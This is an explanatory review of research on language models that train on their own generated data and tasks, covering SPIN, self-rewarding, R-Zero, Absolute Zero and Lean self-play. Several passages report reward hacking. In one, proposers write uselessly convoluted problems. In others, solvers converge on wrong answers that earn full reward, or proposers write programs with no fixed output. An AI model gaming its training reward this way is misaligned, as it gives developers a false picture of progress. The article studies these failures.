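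Whatever the mixture, a developer can keep one judge or one set of human ratings out of training. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out score falls, the student is past its best performance, and further training against that judge will make it worse.

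## Models that write their own training tasks, from 2024

The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a teacher or judge. To keep improving on synthetic data, that model has to learn from its own answers, scores or tasks. In 2022, STaR showed that a model can learn from its own correct solutions when people supply the problems and answers. From 2024, researchers removed more of this outside help, which was a harder test of whether a model can improve by training on data it generates.

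### Playing against an earlier version

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SPIN, which starts from a fine-tuned model. The current model writes its own answer to each prompt in the fine-tuning data. Training then teaches the next version to prefer the reference answer in the data to the model's own answer.

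One prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The reference answer includes a disclaimer that it lacks current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The model at first gave exact and probably invented figures, such as 55 per cent by car. After one round of SPIN, it described the options without percentages.

The training loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

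z = λ [log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) − log(p_new(y′)/p_old(y′))]

The loss falls as the new version makes the reference answer more likely and the old version's answer less likely. If training finds the best solution, the new probabilities are proportional to

p_old · (p_ref/p_old)^(1/λ)

where p_ref is the probability of an answer in the reference data. Suppose the reference data give a cautious answer 90 per cent of the time and the model does so 50 per cent of the time. With λ = 2, the model's figure rises to 75, 84 and then 87 per cent. It never passes 90, because once p_old equals p_ref the second factor is 1 and nothing changes.

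SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with 2.66 points coming in the first round and almost nothing in the last. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers added less than a point. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers limit how far the model can improve, and they describe that limit as human performance. But the answers came from UltraChat, a set of conversations that ChatGPT had generated. SPIN was therefore useful for getting more out of a stronger model's data, but it did not take the model beyond the level of that data.

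### Marking its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the reference answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of 5. A fixed model then wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each and scored them itself. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They repeated the process with the improved model.

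| | After fine-tuning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The second row shows that the model became a slightly better judge, although the new data contained no examples of judging, so each round could start with better labels than the last. The win rates in the first row are based on GPT-4's judgments, and LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so the doubling is hard to interpret. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and still preferred the later versions.

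The gains in mathematics were small, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and suspected that their seed prompts contained too little reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

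Self-rewarding can work only if a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it then accepts 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 71 per cent of the answers it keeps are right, and it can learn from that 11-point improvement. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of right answers stays at 60 per cent and the model learns nothing from the selection.

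*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this gap between checking answers and producing them. On GSM8K, with one way of checking, a scaled version of the gap was −1.62 per cent for the smallest Qwen1.5 model, 7.46 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and −6.09 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. A negative gap means that the model's own filter made its answers worse. When the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned before giving a verdict, its gap was about 1.8 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will be a useful judge of its own work, or that one judging prompt will suit every model.

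### More reliable or more able

With a verifier, a model doesn't have to judge its own answers, but researchers disagree about what it learns this way. After DeepSeek-R1, many believed that reinforcement learning with checkable answers taught models new ways to reason. Others think it only makes models produce more often what they could already produce occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The trained models solved more problems than the models they started from when given one attempt, but fewer when k was large. This held across several model families and training algorithms, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

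An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen. The original model solves the first problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent but cuts the second to zero:

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The study also found that the original models could already generate the trained models' reasoning. Distillation, by contrast, could add reasoning patterns the student model lacked.

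One weakness of the test is that a model allowed many attempts can guess the right answer. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. It is also debatable whether a very rare success counts as an ability. A model that finds a proof once in a million attempts has it "in its distribution", but nobody could use it. The result also does not hold for every model, since the PaLM 2 model trained with ReST-EM had outperformed its original even when both could make many attempts.

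Most later replies tried to change the training instead of disputing the measurement. *Rewarding the Unlikely* gives extra weight to rare correct answers. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xiao Liang and others that kept reinforcement learning productive for longer by having the model write variations of its problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that this training can extend reasoning "Beyond the Base Model".

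The choice of problems is likely to matter. If a proof needs two ideas and the model finds each independently once in 1,000 attempts, it finds both once in a million, and reinforcement learning will probably never have a success to reward. But if the model first practises on two easier problems until it finds each idea half the time, it finds both in a quarter of its attempts. Sharpening on the right sequence of problems can therefore produce what looks like a new ability. The difficulty is finding that sequence, and in self-play the model has to find it.

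### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and others published in 2025, one model both proposes and solves tasks about code. For instance, it might write a function that sorts a list and returns every second item, with the input [5, 2, 9, 1]. A Python interpreter runs the function and gets [1, 5]. The model then must predict that output without running the code. The interpreter's output serves as the correct answer, so people don't have to supply problems or answers. According to Mishra, training on these tasks also improved the model's performance in mathematics.

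R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and others (2025), applies the idea to mathematics without an interpreter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe how it works. The proposer writes a question, the solver answers it several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If a share p of the answers agree with that label, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

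minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. With ten answers, the reward before the penalty is 1 if five agree, 0.6 if seven agree and 0 if all ten do. The solver then trains on questions of middling difficulty and earns a reward for matching the majority. If the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

Wang, Li and colleagues ran both methods on the same Qwen3 base models. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 46.5 with Absolute Zero and to 48.9 with R-Zero. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 49.3 to 52.7 and 54.7 respectively. The models improved without any human problems to practise on, though some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, since base models have had little training in that.

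### Rise and decline

If a model could keep setting itself useful problems, more rounds should help. Wang, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on 500 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight | Distinct correct approaches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
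| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

This is worse than sharpening, which would at least raise the figures in the first column. The test accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, so some of the decline could come from a change in how the model writes its answers. But scores for the other methods run for 15 rounds also rose, levelled off and fell.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report a similar limit in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* for a method in which models train on their own provisional labels. Three rounds of training raised the average score of a small Qwen mathematics model by 3.2 points, to 40.3, and that of a larger one by 5.3 points, to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or lowered the scores.

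One cause is that the questions become too similar. Mishra points out that R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of questions within a batch, so it doesn't catch reworded problems or repeats from earlier rounds. Mishra's alternative sorts problems into 128 groups by meaning and rewards the proposer more for problems in groups it has rarely visited. This beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on a set of American competition problems. However, the method relied on human data, because the groups came from the human-written MATH training problems.

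Seed data also make a proposer's tasks more varied. Yu, Mou and colleagues had models generate 1,000 requests each and measured the variety of the requests with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct items. Without seeds, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0. Prompting that drew on the whole pool of 175 tasks from *Self-Instruct* scored 29.1, higher than the pool's own score of 20.0.

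Wang, Li and colleagues propose stopping before the decline. After each round, they train a 160-million-parameter model on that round's questions and answers, then check how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. When the difference is close to zero, the loop is repeating itself. In the R-Zero run, this happened in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping on this signal raised the average final accuracy of the existing methods from 39.0 to 46.3 by avoiding the decline, but it does not help the model learn anything further.

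### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to keep self-play productive for much longer. They attributed the usual stall to reward hacking, in which a proposer rewarded only for difficulty learns to write problems that are hard in useless ways.

Their method, published in April 2026, works towards a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. They sampled these from the statements made for Goedel-Prover, after removing easy ones and any that other models had identified as false. For each problem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts every problem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. A third copy of the model, the guide, rates each invented problem. The proposer's reward is

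(1 − s) × G

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed and G is the guide's score. The first factor counts as zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. The guide's score is

G = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved problem runs from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. If complexity is 3 or 4, G is 0.

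If the unsolved problem is an inequality about the sides of a triangle, the proposer might write a version that assumes the sides are in order of length. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the difficulty factor is 0.75. With a relevance of 4 and no complexity or redundancy, G is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the reward is 5.25. The proposer might instead join several loosely related claims with "or". If the solver proves that statement once in eight attempts, the difficulty factor is higher, at 0.875, but a complexity of 3 makes the reward zero.

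Without the guide, the proposer learned to write the second kind. Late in training, more than 80 per cent of its problems had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the original problems, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver had more problems it could train on than with the guide, but it made less progress on the original set.

The researchers fitted a curve to the share of problems solved at least once, and its ceiling was 7 per cent higher than with their best ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million generated proofs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each.

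That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because Bailey and colleagues measure success on the same problems the small model trains on. By then the small model had generated about 1,900 proofs for every problem in the set, counting proofs of the invented problems, while the large one had four tries and no practice. The result shows that self-play is a good way to use computation on a particular list of hard problems, but not that the small model would do better on a new list.

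The self-play result is better evidence in the dispute over sharpening. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved nearly 10 per cent of these within 8 million attempts, starting early in the run, and Lean accepts only valid proofs, so these were not lucky guesses. Some of the gain could come from the extra attempts, but the invented problems apparently led the solver to proofs that direct practice had missed.

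Most of the gain came from tying each invented problem to an unsolved one. When the proposer wrote problems from a general prompt, without the guide or a target, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The guide added less, raising the fitted ceiling from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 per cent.

When the solver was trained with one popular algorithm, its attempts became so alike that it proved each problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

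Part of the guidance also came from outside the model. Researchers refined the guide's instructions after reading flawed problems from a long trial run, and GPT-4.1 mini supplied 2,048 examples of correctly formatted ratings.

### Keeping bad tasks out

Lean automatically rejects invalid problems, but most software does not. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, May 2026) studied what happens when invalid tasks get into the training data, using a loop like Absolute Zero's with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The filter admitted a task only if its program ran and gave the same output twice.

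They rewarded the solver either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its own other answers. In the second case, an answer shared by k of n attempts earns k/n. Suppose a program's correct output is 7. If 10 of 16 answers are 7 and 6 are 8, each right answer earns 0.625. If all 16 are 8, each wrong answer earns 1. Because those rewards are identical, they provide no training signal to correct the error.

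The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged either by the interpreter's output or by the output the proposer itself had claimed. The table gives accuracy at predicting outputs. It started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in a simple language with 15 operations:

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python, filtered | Python, unfiltered | Simple language, filtered | Simple language, unfiltered |
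|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Its own claim | Interpreter | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |

Even the solver that never saw a true answer did almost as well as the one that did when the filter was used. Every design failed in Python without the filter. The solvers rewarded for agreement converged on the same wrong answers, and within about 200 steps they earned nearly full reward while getting almost everything wrong.

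Rewarding solvers for the true output did not help, because the proposer began to write programs with no single right output. For example, printing a Python set of words can give a different order each time. In the simple language, which has no such programs, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy.

Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice. When it let through 5 per cent of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely moved. When it let through 40 per cent, accuracy on output prediction fell to 0.004. An average that included other tests still looked normal, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the drop.

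Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, but their evidence comes from one small model and tasks with short outputs. The filter is also itself a verifier, so the model relied on outside information to improve. Even with the filter, learning stopped late in training, when fewer than 1 per cent of the proposed tasks qualified and the model had used up the stored ones. In the Lean runs, even valid problems were sometimes useless.

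Both experiments depend on exact checks, as does most work on self-play. Nothing reliably measures success on essays or research ideas, so a proposer cannot use the solver's success rate to estimate how hard such a task is. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The models chose correctly 36 to 54 per cent of the time without a rubric and 64 to 84 per cent with one. Even with a rubric, a solver training against such a judge would find many wrong answers that the judge would reward.

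### Models that do AI research

"Self-improvement" can also mean that a model helps to build its successor. It might write training code, run experiments or design better environments, and the next model benefits even if it never trains on the first one's answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, puts this in a separate category from training on self-generated data. The evidence about stalled self-play is of little use in judging this kind of self-improvement, because experiments bring in new information from outside the model.

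Anthropic has published the most specific figures. Chen, Wang and Qu cite its statement that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

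The code figures measure the share of code written by AI, but not how much this sped up research. The 26 per cent figure is more relevant, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could overrate Claude's work. The rise from under 1 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss for that reason, although a bias that changed between model versions could exaggerate it.

In the essay that Chen, Wang and Qu discuss, Anthropic also said that choosing which problems matter was still a bottleneck. Automatic checks can show whether an experiment worked but not whether it was worth running, and people still made most of those choices.
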